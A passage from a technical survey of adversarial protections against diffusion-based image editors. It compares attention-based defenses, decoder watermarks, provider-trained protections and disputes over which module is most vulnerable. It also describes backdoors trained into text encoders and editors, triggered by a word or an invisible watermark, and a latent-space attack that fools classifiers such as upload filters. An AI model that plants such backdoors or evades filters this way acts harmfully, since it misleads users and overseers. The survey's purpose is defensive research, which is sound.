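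They tested the idea by intervening in Kontext before they optimised any perturbation. When they forced all canvas attention onto the reference in the early blocks, the output gradually changed from an edit into a copy as they included more blocks. When they deleted the attention instead, the model still followed the instruction. With a plain black picture as the reference, forcing the attention produced a black output, and deleting it produced a new image that fitted the prompt.

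VETO makes attention less selective. For one canvas token, let q be the way its reference attention is distributed among the individual reference tokens. Grebe and colleagues maximise the entropy

H = −Σ a_j ln a_j = r·H(q) − r ln r

where a_j is the weight on reference token j and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is largest when all the tokens receive equal weight. If r is 0.3 and all of it goes to a single token, H is 0.36. If the same 0.3 is spread evenly over 1,024 reference tokens, H is 2.44. A canvas token that should become an eye then receives an average of the whole photograph instead of the matching eye. VETO adds the same quantity for the opposite direction, in which reference tokens attend to the canvas, because the transformer updates both groups from block to block.

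A larger share for the reference also increases H, which is 6.33 when r = 0.9 and the spread is even. VETO and Copying-as-Defense therefore both aim to raise r, and only DeContext lowers it. Unlike Copying-as-Defense, VETO also scatters the attention within the photograph.

Abdel Magid and colleagues object that lowering r doesn't remove what the text tokens have already absorbed from the photograph. They also object to using the average r̄, because if attention were evenly distributed in the full-body photograph whose face covers 49 of 1,024 tokens, an attacker could cut r̄ by 95 per cent without affecting the face.

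Shen and colleagues found a related weakness themselves. When they asked Kontext to put a person into a mountain hiking scene with a new pose, a backpack and snowy peaks, DeContext made very little difference. They think the text dominates such edits, so the reference receives little attention even without DeContext. The person remained recognisable, though, so the little attention that was left must have been enough to preserve the likeness. They suggest suppressing attention to sensitive regions instead of the whole photograph.

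### Prompts, blocks and computing time

The owner doesn't know what prompt will be used to edit the photograph, so DeContext draws one of 60 instructions, such as "Add a hat to this person", at every step. VETO and Copying-as-Defense use an empty prompt instead. FIBO Edit can't run on an empty prompt alone, so both methods add one automatically written description per photograph for that editor.

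The methods also act at different depths. Kontext's transformer starts with 19 double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and images but let them attend to each other, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Shen and colleagues measured high attention to the reference in the early and middle parts of the network and chose to suppress it in the first 26 single-stream blocks. This lowered face similarity to 0.13, compared with 0.52 when they suppressed attention in all the double-stream blocks.

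The objective in Copying-as-Defense depends only on the first ten double-stream blocks, so the program can skip the other 47. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured 0.65 seconds per step on Kontext, compared with 1.23 for DeContext. The full 1,000-step search took 10.8 minutes, but it had surpassed the final results of DeContext and Diff-PGD by step 300, after about three minutes.

VETO needs only the first block on FLUX.2 but uses all eight double-stream blocks on FIBO Edit. It runs for 100 steps, each averaged over ten time steps, using an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next. On an 80 GB A100, it took about 70 seconds per photograph and 34 GB of memory for FLUX.2. DeContext, also with 100 steps, took 2 minutes 49 seconds and 66 GB.

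VETO's most unusual choice concerns the canvas. DeContext fills it with pure noise during optimisation, which matches a real edit only at the first denoising step. Grebe and colleagues use a noisy version of the perturbed photograph:

canvas = (1 − t)·E(x + δ) + t·n

The photograph now enters the network twice, as canvas and as reference, and VETO takes the gradient only through the canvas. A gradient through the reference worked much worse on FLUX.2, raising edit success by 19 percentage points, and gave the same edit success on FIBO Edit. This is surprising, because in a real edit the perturbed photograph enters only as the reference. Grebe and colleagues argue that a canvas made from the photograph resembles a real, half-finished edit, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why the gradient should avoid the reference.

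### How the three methods were tested

Shen and colleagues tested whether the generated pictures still resembled the person, using photographs of 50 people from each of two face collections. They perturbed the photographs for Kontext with 800 steps and a budget of 0.1, or about 13/255 if colours run from −1 to 1, and generated 30 pictures per person with each of two prompts that weren't among the 60. For "a photo of this person", face similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ and from 0.78 to 0.16 on the other collection. A face detector found a face in almost every output, so the editor was still producing faces, but they didn't resemble the person in the photograph. Halving the budget left the CelebA-HQ score at 0.36, while increasing it to 0.15 lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.11.

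In further tests with four editing instructions, similarity fell by an average of 73 per cent. One instruction, "Add glasses to this person", is also in the pool of 60, and another is close to one in the pool, so these results are weaker evidence of how the method performs on unknown prompts. The method also worked when Shen and colleagues optimised it for Step1X-Edit, another transformer-based editor, reducing similarity from around 0.6 to between 0.08 and 0.17.

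These tests don't measure whether the editor followed the instruction. Abdel Magid and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if it made the requested change and still showed the right person. They used 20 real portraits from InpaintGuardBench and 30 synthetic full-body photographs from BodyBench, with 15 instructions for each picture. All the methods had a budget of 12/255. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded, so lower values mean better protection.

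| Editor and photographs | Unprotected | Diff-PGD | DeContext | Copying-as-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, portraits | 82.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| Kontext, full-body | 81.6 | 44.2 | 24.9 | 5.1 |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0 | 52.7 | 59.7 | 18.3 |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8 | 47.6 | 66.4 | 56.4 |
| Average | 81.4 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 24.0 |

Copying-as-Defense has the best average, 24.0 per cent, against 43.0 for DeContext and 81.4 without protection. Results differ greatly between editors. DeContext stops most edits on Kontext, the editor Shen and colleagues designed it for. On FIBO Edit, DeContext stops few edits, and Copying-as-Defense also usually fails on full-body photographs, where Diff-PGD does better.

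Diff-PGD's scores look inconsistent with the failure that Shen and colleagues reported because the two papers measured different things. Diff-PGD is weak at hiding a person but moderately good at spoiling an edit. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' test, face similarity on Kontext portraits was still 0.75 with Diff-PGD, compared with 0.91 without protection, which agrees with the earlier finding. But almost half the edits failed, since visible artefacts or an incomplete change are enough for an edit to count as a failure.

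The full-body results only weakly support the argument about small faces. DeContext did worse on full-body photographs than on portraits, by 4 percentage points on Kontext and 7 on FIBO Edit. Copying-as-Defense, whose objective treats each token separately to avoid this problem, did 38 points worse on FIBO Edit.

"Copying" also overstates how closely the outputs match the input. Face similarity would stay near 1 if the editor returned its input, but with Copying-as-Defense it was 0.33 for portraits on Kontext and 0.16 on FIBO Edit. Abdel Magid and colleagues say that the copies are often lossy and that failed FIBO edits can contain visible artefacts. This may be because a perturbation can attract attention only by distorting the reference tokens, so the editor copies the distorted tokens instead of the original photograph. The scores are much stronger evidence that the edit fails than that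 the editor copies, though an owner who wants the edit to fail may not care.

Grebe and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 synthetic pictures, each with one instruction. Half of the instructions change something within the existing scene, and half move the subject to a new one. The instructions cover ordinary editing, defamation and graphic violence in equal parts. The editing models were FLUX.2, with compressed weights, and FIBO Edit. A vision-language model judged all the edits, and human raters checked them.

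They also tried five budgets, from 4/255 to 32/255, and for each method chose the one that best balanced edit success and visibility. This is fairer than a fixed budget because the methods produce very different patterns. On FLUX.2, the edit success rate was 3.3 per cent with VETO at 4/255 and 31.3 per cent with DeContext at 32/255.

That comparison put DeContext at a disadvantage, because it ran for 100 steps instead of its usual 800. In a smaller test with 30 pictures and a budget of 12/255, using 800 steps lowered the rate of successful edits from 46.7 to 13.3 per cent. VETO still did better, with 6.7 per cent at a third of the budget, but the gap was much smaller. Grebe and colleagues also kept DeContext's setting of attacking the first 26 single-stream blocks, although FLUX.2 has 48 of them and Kontext 38.

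Their benchmark also tests repeated editing attempts, a question Salman and colleagues left open. With five random seeds per instruction, the chance that at least one edit succeeded rose from 3.3 to 7.3 per cent for VETO, and from 31.3 to 51.7 per cent for DeContext. One perturbation can also protect an image against two editors. When Grebe and colleagues combined the gradients from FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit at a budget of 12/255, edit success was 1.7 per cent on FLUX.2 and 7.7 per cent on FIBO Edit.

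### Does the direction matter?

Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only whether the search lowered or raised attention to the reference, keeping the blocks, the budget and the number of steps the same. On full-body photographs in Kontext, edit success was 80.7 per cent when the search lowered attention, almost the same as without protection, and 5.1 per cent when it raised attention.

The test behind this contrast used double-stream blocks, where Shen and colleagues had already found that suppression works badly. The full DeContext method, which acts on single-stream blocks, reached 24.9 per cent on the same photographs and editor. The experiment therefore shows only that lowering attention is a poor choice in the early blocks. The manual interventions have the same limitation, because they deleted attention only in double-stream blocks, and the later blocks could still attend to the photograph.

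Grebe and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. They replaced only VETO's entropy objective with plain suppression, and edit success on FLUX.2 rose by 5 points to about 8 per cent, compared with 81 per cent without protection. Suppression in the very first double-stream block was thus still highly effective, although the other paper found it useless in double-stream blocks. The two papers differ in their editors, optimisers, canvas and gradient route. On FLUX.2, sending the gradient through the reference weakened VETO more than reversing its attention objective did. The objective mattered more on FIBO Edit, where suppression raised edit success by 19 points, from 10 to about 29 per cent.

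Grebe and colleagues also tested an objective that changes only the spread of the attention. They rescaled the reference weights to add up to one before computing the entropy, which removes the reward for a larger r. Edit success rose by 7 points on FLUX.2 and by 10 on FIBO Edit, so scattering the attention alone is less effective than scattering and increasing it together.

Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. With DeContext applied, FIBO Edit's average success rate was 63 per cent in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests and 15 per cent in Grebe and colleagues', which used a somewhat larger budget of 16/255. The baselines account for part of the difference, at 81 per cent in one paper and 58 per cent in the other. The photographs, instructions, judges and optimiser settings also differed. VETO's 3.3 per cent and Copying-as-Defense's 24.0 per cent can't be used to rank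 the two methods, because neither paper tests the other's method and results vary this much between papers.

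## The decoder, the text encoder and the model weights as targets

The decoder never receives the source photograph. Its only input is the finished latent, so a perturbation δ can affect the decoder only by changing the encoder's output, and only as far as the denoising network passes that change on. If G stands for the whole denoising process and y for the prompt, the edited picture is

x̃ = D(G(E(x + δ), y))

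With partial noising, some of the change reaches the decoder directly, while in FLUX.1 Kontext it gets there only through the information that passes from the reference tokens to the canvas tokens.

### What the decoder does with a wrong latent

The decoder doesn't compare the latent with the photograph. If the latent resembles that of another natural picture, the decoder produces a clean picture of the wrong thing, like the trees that replaced a pineapple in Guo and colleagues' tests. If the latent is mostly noise, the decoded picture is too. In both cases the decoder works as trained, and the error comes from an earlier stage.

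For a small shift Δ in the latent, the output is approximately

D(z + Δ) ≈ D(z) + JΔ

where J, the decoder's Jacobian, describes how strongly each pixel value responds to each latent value. The response depends on the direction of the shift. For example, a shift of length 1 might change the picture by 20 colour levels in one direction and by 2 in another. PhotoGuard's encoder attack measures distance in the latent space, so it counts both shifts as equal. An attack that computes its objective from the decoded picture backpropagates through J and so favours shifts that have a large effect on the pixels. Li and colleagues' variance-expansion loss works against this by making the decoder less sensitive, and the next section compares the decoder's sensitivity with that of the other modules.

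### FaceLock's objective

FaceLock, the portrait protection from Wang and colleagues, computes its objective from the decoded picture:

maximise −S(D(E(x + δ)), x) + λ·F(D(E(x + δ)), x) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

S is the similarity score from a face-recognition model, F is a distance between general image features, and λ weights the second term. The formula in the body of the paper lacks the minus sign, so implementing it as written would make the face easier to recognise.

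Wang and colleagues leave the denoising network out of the search because running the whole diffusion process there would take too much computation. This also removes the prompt from the objective. The shortcut depends on the network carrying the altered face from the source latent into the edit.

They arrived at this objective after three simpler designs failed. They illustrate this with one portrait, edited using the prompt "Let the person wear a police suit". Without protection, the edited face had a similarity of 0.97 to the source. A perturbation optimised against the face-recognition model alone lowered this only to 0.90. Adding the autoencoder lowered it to 0.27, but people could still recognise the person. Adding a term for pixel differences in the face mainly shifted the colours, and similarity rose to 0.66. Replacing that term with the feature distance F gave a similarity of 0.09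 and a visibly different face.

The attack behind the 0.27 result fooled the recognition model without changing the face much for a human viewer, so a low similarity score alone doesn't prove that a portrait is safe from impersonation.

Wang and colleagues say the first design fails because diffusion models tend to remove adversarial perturbations during sampling. But the second design also ignores sampling and works much better, so the first more likely fails because it leaves out the autoencoder. The encoder discards fine detail, and a perturbation optimised without it may never reach the latent. It is harder to tell how much the decoder adds, because the implementation of FaceLock also includes EditShield's loss, which pushes the latent away from the original.

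### Using the decoder to fool a classifier

An attacker can also use the decoder to make adversarial pictures for a different system. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, target image classifiers. They encode a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, change the latent z, and submit the decoded picture D(z) to the classifier. The search maximises

average of ℓ(K(r(D(z))), label) − λ · average of max(0, |D(z) − x| − ε)

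Here K is a classifier whose weights the attacker has, ℓ is its loss for the correct label, and r is a random resize and crop. The second term penalises colour values that differ from the original by more than the budget of 16/255. For a 256×256 picture, the search adjusts 4,096 latent values instead of 196,608 colour values.

The decoder turns small latent changes into smooth changes spread over many pixels. A search in pixel space tends to find fine noise that is often specific to one classifier. Shaar and colleagues therefore expected their pictures to be better at fooling classifiers the attacker doesn't have. In tests with 1,000 pictures made using ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, the attack fooled four transformer-based classifiers 86.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.8 per cent for the best earlier method. It did slightly worse than the best earlier method on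 the other convolutional classifiers.

The budget is less strict here than in PGD, because the search penalises violations but doesn't clip them. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder also has a typical reconstruction error of about 14 levels. If those errors were normally distributed, about a quarter of the colour values would be off by more than a limit of 16 levels before the attack began.

Using the autoencoder to attack a classifier is a different threat from disrupting an edit. The attacker needs no prompt and succeeds if the classifier, for instance a filter that screens uploads, assigns the wrong label. A perturbation against an editor has to survive the encoder and give the photograph a misleading latent. The classifier objective doesn't favour such a latent, so an editor might still edit the picture normally.

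### Backdoors in the text encoder and the denoising network

An attacker who controls the copy of a model that people download can train a backdoor into its weights instead of looking for a weakness that training left by accident. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, so testing it on ordinary photographs and prompts is unlikely to reveal the change.

In most editors only the prompt passes through the text encoder, so a perturbed photograph can't affect it, but an attacker can alter the encoder itself to add a backdoor. The altered encoder gives normal vectors for most prompts, but a particular word or unusual character makes it output the vectors of a different prompt. If a request for a black cow on the beach contains this trigger, the denoising network might receive the vectors for a cow in a snowstorm. The photograph, the denoising network and the decoder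 are all intact, so the edit could look flawless but follow the wrong instruction. Every editor that uses the altered encoder has the same backdoor.

The source photograph can also carry a backdoor's trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) describes such a backdoor for InstructPix2Pix. An existing watermarking model adds an invisible mark to the photograph, and the attacker trains the editor to respond to it. Similar marks had already worked as triggers for image classifiers, but it was unclear whether they would work for diffusion models. If the backdoor is in the denoising network, the mark has to survive compression by the encoder.

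### Decoders that add a watermark

The provider of a model can use the same access to trace its output. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, fine-tune the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a 48-bit message. They first train a separate network, the extractor, to recover such messages from pictures. Then they adjust the decoder to minimise

L = L_message + λ·L_image

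where L_message is the extractor's error and L_image is the perceptual difference from the original decoder's output. Fine-tuning takes about a minute on one GPU and fewer than 500 pictures. The denoising network stays the same, so the watermark doesn't affect how well the editor follows the prompt. In the editing test, the typical difference from an unmarked edit was about 7 levels, and the decoder learned to put the changes in textured areas, where people are unlikely to notice them.

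A picture counts as marked if at least 41 of the 48 bits match. An unrelated picture should match each bit with probability one half, so it would pass by chance about three times in ten million.

The extractor recovered 99 per cent of the bits from ordinary edits, and 94 per cent after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. Inpainting is harder to trace if the editor copies back the original pixels outside the mask, because those pixels never pass through the decoder. With masks that covered 27 per cent of the picture on average, the extractor recovered 89 per cent of the bits, or about 43 of 48. Also cropping the result to a tenth of its area reduced this to 76 per cent, or about 36 bits, which is below the threshold. A small alteration to a large photograph may therefore escape detection.

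The watermark is also easy to remove for anyone who has the original autoencoder. Fernandez and colleagues found that encoding and decoding a marked picture with it erased the message, with a typical pixel error of at most 9 levels. They consider access to the original a strong assumption, since a provider doesn't have to release it. But when the autoencoder is public, as with Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2, anyone can erase the message this way or put the original decoder back.

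Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, offer a way around the second problem. They train a network W to add the message m to the latent:

z_w = z + a·W(z, m)

where a is the strength of the watermark. The provider can then fine-tune either the decoder or the diffusion model to reproduce the effect. If the diffusion model itself generates marked latents, the original decoder still produces marked pictures, so swapping decoders doesn't help. Before this fine-tuning step, the latent watermark kept 95.2 per cent of its bits on average under various distortions, compared with 97.8 per cent for a watermark added to the pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues tested generation on ImageNet, and an editor would add the complication of copied source pixels.

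### Protection that the provider trains into the model

A watermark identifies an edit afterwards but doesn't prevent it. Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, have the provider train a protective backdoor into the encoder, much as Salman and colleagues had proposed. The owner sends a photograph to the provider, which passes it once through a VAE and returns the reconstruction h(x). The reconstruction contains faint noise that depends on the photograph, and this noise is the trigger. The provider trains the new encoder E′ to minimise

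‖D(E′(x)) − x‖ + α‖E′(h(x)) − E′(x_target)‖

where x_target is a black picture and α is 0.5. The first term keeps the encoder working on ordinary photographs. The second gives a marked photograph nearly the same latent as the black picture. PhotoGuard pursues a similar goal with a grey picture, but has to do it by changing the photograph within a small budget.

GuardDoor marks a photograph in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.8 for PhotoGuard. Zeng and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 400 portraits and paintings. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-4o rated GuardDoor's protection 9.98 and that of PhotoGuard's encoder attack 5.58. GuardDoor's marks were also much less visible, with an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.05, compared with 0.27. Fine-tuning changed the reconstructions of ordinary pictures by about 5 levels.

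Zeng and colleagues create the trigger with Stable Diffusion's own pre-trained VAE and leave the editor's decoder unchanged, so the editor's output probably contains similar noise even when the source photograph was unprotected. A legitimate user who tried to edit that output again might get a black picture. Their test sets contain photographs and paintings, so the scores don't address this case.

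*VisiLock* (Le and Fu, 2026) trains a version of InstructPix2Pix that works only when the source picture contains a visual trigger, which authorised users add. The new model is trained to match the original editor's results on pictures with the trigger and a degraded editor's useless results on all others. Both of these editors stay frozen during training. Le and Fu start the new model as a copy of the degraded editor to make it harder for someone to recover the full editor by fine-tuning.

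With the trigger, the edits scored 0.73 on a measure of semantic similarity, about the same as the original editor, compared with 0.07 without it. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) calls this approach model locking and notes that far fewer methods exist for it than for watermarking.

VisiLock mainly protects the owner of the model, while GuardDoor protects the owner of a photograph. If processing destroys the trigger, a photograph protected by GuardDoor becomes editable again, whereas an authorised VisiLock user can no longer edit.

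Grebe and colleagues object that such protections depend on safeguards that someone running an unrestricted editor doesn't have to keep. The objection is strong for both methods as tested, because the original weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and InstructPix2Pix are already public. A provider could avoid this problem by locking a new model before its first release, but a photograph's owner would still need protection against every other editor.

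### Access and effects by stage

| Stage | Access needed | What is changed | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, through the photograph | Encoder weights | Pixels | A distorted edit or one unfaithful to the source, often still following the prompt |
| Denoising network, through the photograph | Encoder and denoising network weights | Pixels | A failed edit, a stranger's face or a poor copy of the source |
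| Encoder and decoder, through the photograph (FaceLock) | Autoencoder and face-recognition weights | Pixels | The requested edit with a different face |
| Decoder as a tool against a classifier | Autoencoder weights and a substitute classifier | The latent, decoded into a new picture | A nearly unchanged picture with a wrong label |
| Text encoder | Control over the copy that people run | Text encoder weights | Normal edits, except that a trigger in the prompt brings up other content |
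| Denoising network | Control over the copy that people run | Denoising network weights | Normal edits, except when the photograph contains a hidden mark |
| Decoder (Stable Signature) | The provider's control over the release | Decoder weights | A normal edit with an invisible watermark |
| Encoder (GuardDoor) | The provider's control over the release, and the owner's photograph | Encoder weights and pixels | A black or meaningless picture if the photograph is marked |
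| Whole editor (VisiLock) | The provider's control over the release | Editor weights | Useless edits unless the photograph contains the trigger |

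## Which stage gives way

Researchers disagree about which stage of a latent diffusion editor is most vulnerable, partly because the question has two meanings. It can mean which stage's output an attacker should use in the objective to spoil the edit most. It can also mean which stage amplifies a change of a few colour levels enough to do damage.

The two answers can differ for the same attack. If an attacker computes the objective L in the denoising network, its gradient at the pixels is

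∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_z L

where J is the encoder's Jacobian, which describes how each latent value responds to each pixel value. PGD raises L in whatever way is easiest. That may mean pushing the latent a long way, rather than finding a small latent change that confuses the network. The objective is then in the denoising network, but the growth happens in the encoder.

With Δ for the shift in the latent and Δx̃ for the change in the edited picture, the overall growth is

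‖Δx̃‖/‖δ‖ = (‖Δ‖/‖δ‖) × (‖Δx̃‖/‖Δ‖)

The encoder determines the first factor, and the denoising network and decoder determine the second. Measuring only the finished edits gives the product of the two, which is enough to rank objectives but not to identify the stage where the growth happens.

### The case against the encoder

Xue and colleagues argue that the encoder is the weak point, even in attacks designed for the denoising network. They perturbed 600 pictures (anime, portraits, landscapes and artworks) using AdvDM, PhotoGuard's encoder attack, and Mist, which adds an encoder objective to AdvDM's. The attacks used 100 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

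Xue and colleagues first compared the largest change in any latent value with the largest change in any pixel value, after normalising both. The latent change was far larger for all three methods, by up to about ten times. One of these methods, AdvDM, has the denoising network's prediction error as its objective. Xue and colleagues conclude that the gradient takes a shortcut through the encoder. However, the ratio depends on the single most displaced of 16,384 latent values, so it is a poor measure of how far the latent moves as a whole.

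They then encoded and decoded the perturbed pictures without denoising, and found the same faults as in the edits. With AdvDM, the reconstructions and edits were both contorted and full of stray colours, while with PhotoGuard and Mist, they both showed the target pattern. The faults were therefore already in the latent before denoising began.

This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, though. Their SDEdit examples use strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, so the editor adds noise for only the first 20 or 30 per cent of the schedule. The prompts, such as "a portrait photo", require hardly any change. Such an edit preserves most of the source latent, so the result would resemble the plain reconstruction whichever stage was more fragile.

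In their third experiment, they left out the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent, with the same prediction error as the objective. The budget was 0.5 per latent value, by their count nearly ten times the pixel budget. The denoising network's noise estimates still looked reasonable.

Xue and colleagues suggest that the denoising network resists attack because its inputs are random. It is trained to produce the correct output for each latent under many different draws of noise, so an attacker's fixed shift to the latent has to cause errors whatever noise is added. The encoder is trained only on clean photographs, without this added noise.

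The shift is still detectable under the noise, however. With α_t = 0.6, a shift of 0.5 becomes 0.3 per value, which looks small beside noise of size 0.8. But over all 16,384 values the shift has a length of 0.3 × 128 ≈ 38, while the noise along that direction is typically only 0.8. A network sensitive to that direction would easily detect the shift, so if the network resists it, the reason must be what it learned from noisy inputs.

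An edit can also fail when the denoising network is robust enough to predict the noise exactly. Its estimate of the clean latent is then z + Δ, so the encoder's error, Δ, reaches the decoder unchanged. This would explain why the edits have the same faults as the reconstructions.

The paper also compares how the objectives affect edits. A higher FID here means the edits differ more from clean pictures, and human raters gave higher scores for stronger protection.

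| Perturbation | Objective | FID, weakest edit | FID, middle | FID, strongest edit | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62 | 73 | 84 | 1.16 |
| AdvDM | Denoising network | 252 | 254 | 297 | 2.03 |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder | 342 | 369 | 375 | 3.23 |
| Mist | Both | 347 | 367 | 372 | 3.19 |

PhotoGuard used Mist's target picture in this test, so the two differ mainly in Mist's added denoiser objective. Adding it changed the FID by less than five points in either direction, but doubled memory use from about 8 GB to 16 GB and raised the time from about 30 seconds to 65. AdvDM leads on LPIPS for the strongest edits, at 0.63 against 0.58, so the encoder objective's advantage depends partly on the measure.

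### A second test without the encoder

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also tried the latent attack, this time against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a person so that it can generate new ones. Owners can perturb their photographs to make this training fail. Yang and colleagues adapted one such protection, Anti-DreamBooth, to change the latents instead of the pixels, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion directly on the altered latents, so the encoder played no part in the attack.

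When Yang and colleagues decoded the altered latents, the pictures had an unexpected change of style. The fine-tuned model generated pictures much like these. It had learned what the latents contained, without the severe damage that a pixel perturbation causes. They conclude that attacks become much less effective when PGD can't use the encoder's gradient.

This result supports Xue and colleagues' third experiment with a test of the finished pictures. But the test was small and involved training, where a perturbation can corrupt the model's weights. Yang and colleagues note that attacks on MasaCtrl, an editing method that needs no training, do less damage than attacks on fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that bypassing the encoder weakens one attack on DreamBooth, but not how much the encoder contributes to an attack's effect on an ordinary edit.

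### A module-by-module test with the opposite result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, found that the denoising network was the most vulnerable part. They attacked eight modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, each time maximising the distance between the module's output for the perturbed photograph and its output for the original:

maximise ‖f_m(x + δ, y) − f_m(x, y)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

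where f_m is the output of module m and y is the prompt. For modules inside the U-Net, they attacked the outputs at all the denoising steps. Their test set had 100 photographs with five prompts each. They used a budget of 0.1, 15 PGD steps and an editing strength of 0.7.

The pixel differences below are calculated from their PSNR scores. The last column measures how well the edit matches the prompt, so a lower value means a worse edit.

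| Module in the objective | FID | Typical pixel difference from the unperturbed edit | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167.9 | 0 | 34.7 |
| None, with random noise added | 179.0 | 43 | 34.2 |
| Encoder | 172.5 | 42 | 33.8 |
| Layer after the encoder | 168.2 | 40 | 34.5 |
| U-Net, ResNet blocks | 206.3 | 65 | 29.9 |
| U-Net, self-attention | 206.2 | 46 | 32.4 |
| U-Net, cross-attention | 171.3 | 39 | 34.5 |
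| U-Net, feed-forward layers | 190.1 | 54 | 31.7 |
| Layer before the decoder | 202.8 | 55 | 33.2 |
| Decoder | 184.0 | 45 | 34.1 |

Attacking the ResNet blocks, the convolutional parts of the U-Net, worked best by all three measures. Attacking self-attention scored almost as well on FID but changed the edits much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result for cross-attention to the prompt, because the keys and values in those layers come from the text, which perturbing the photograph can't change.

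Most surprisingly, the encoder attack did no more damage than random noise. Its FID was lower, its pixel difference was about the same, and only the match with the prompt was slightly worse. Salman and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two, as did Qiu and colleagues when they tested 24 earlier methods at an editing strength of 0.7, the same as in this study. Glaze, an encoder attack, disrupted edits far more than random noise and slightly more than Zhang and colleagues' own attack.

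The encoder attack in the module test was probably weaker than it could have been. It ran for only 15 steps, while Salman and colleagues used 200. It also had no target and only pushed the latent away from the original. But the attacks on the other modules also ran for 15 steps, so the short search can't be the whole explanation.

A large change inside a module also doesn't prove that the module is at fault. Yang and colleagues found that the perturbation caused little difference in the first half of a pixel-space model's U-Net and a large one in the middle of the second half, but most of it had disappeared by the output. They think the shortcut connections between the two halves weaken the effect. Zhang and colleagues also checked the finished edits, so their ranking of objectives doesn't depend only on changes inside the network.

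### Can both results be right?

Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish where an attack computes its objective from where the perturbation grows. Zhang and colleagues changed only pixels, so every perturbation passed through the encoder before it reached the ResNet blocks. Their experiment shows that these blocks are a good place to compute the objective, but not that a small change in the latent would be enough to disturb them. Xue and colleagues tested for that effect and did not find it.

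An attack on the layer before the decoder produced an FID of 202.8, almost as high as the attack on the ResNet blocks. In Stable Diffusion, this layer is only a small linear map from four channels to four channels, so it is hard to see how the layer itself could be fragile. Its output is useful to an attacker because it reflects everything that has happened in the encoder and the denoising network.

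But the distinction can't explain why the two studies also disagree about which objective is better. In Xue and colleagues' test, the encoder objective produced much higher FIDs than the denoiser objective, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

The amount of noise in the edit may explain much of this. Xue and colleagues edited at strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, where most of a latent shift survives. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7, where Qiu and colleagues measured only about a fifth surviving. An encoder objective weights every shift equally, including those the editor will remove. An objective computed during denoising gives more weight to shifts that still have an effect at the noise levels the editor uses.

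Zhang and colleagues' results for other editors mostly fit this explanation. InstructPix2Pix and the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion receive the source latent, with no noise added, as extra channels at every step.

| Editor | FID, random noise | FID, encoder objective | FID, U-Net objective | Pixel difference, encoder objective | Pixel difference, U-Net objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
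| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 174.4 | 172.7 | 193.4 | 43 | 62 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 179.0 | 172.5 | 206.3 | 42 | 65 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 202.6 | 217.8 | 217.4 | 50 | 62 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, inpainting | 161.1 | 174.8 | 172.3 | 49 | 54 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 167.9 | 180.9 | 175.8 | 82 | 65 |

In the two editors that receive a clean source latent, the encoder objective had a slightly higher FID than the U-Net objective. On InstructPix2Pix, it also changed the pixels considerably more. The U-Net objective was clearly ahead on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which add noise to the source. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also adds noise, but the two objectives had similar FIDs there, so noise isn't the only factor. Even on InstructPix2Pix, the U-Net objective did more to stop the editor from following the prompt. It lowered the prompt match from 34.5 to 31.7, while the encoder objective lowered it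 to 33.9.

Qiu and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods also suggests that choosing the right noise levels matters more than choosing between the encoder and the denoising network. At a strength of 0.7, a denoiser attack called Smooth reached an average FID of 161 on edits, while AdvDM reached only 40. Both use the network's noise estimates, but Smooth emphasises the noisier time steps.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that bears on where the growth happens. They built a perturbation with the U-Net objective on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used it on version 1.5. The two versions have closely related encoders, and an encoder attack scored almost the same on version 1.5 whichever version it was built on. The U-Net attack should therefore also shift the latent by a similar amount in both. But it lowered the match with the prompt from 32.0 to 28.0 on version 2.1 and only from 34.7 to 33.9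 on version 1.5, where random noise did almost as much.

A large latent shift was not enough to make the second edit fail. The outcome seems to depend on how a particular denoising network responds to a particular shift. This is evidence against attributing failed edits to the encoder alone, although the match with the prompt doesn't measure other damage to the picture. Perturbations built on version 1.5 did work on version 2.1, lowering the match to 28.5. Zhang and colleagues infer that version 2.1 inherited the weaknesses of version 1.5 and added its own.

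### Does the encoder shrink perturbations?

Qiu and colleagues seem to contradict Xue and colleagues more directly. They measured how sensitive five encoders are to changes in the picture, using the Lipschitz constant K. This is the smallest number for which

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

holds for any two pictures x and x′. A constant below 1 means that the output always moves less than the input. They calculated it separately for the encoder's two outputs, the mean and the variance.

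| Encoder | K for the mean | K for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 |
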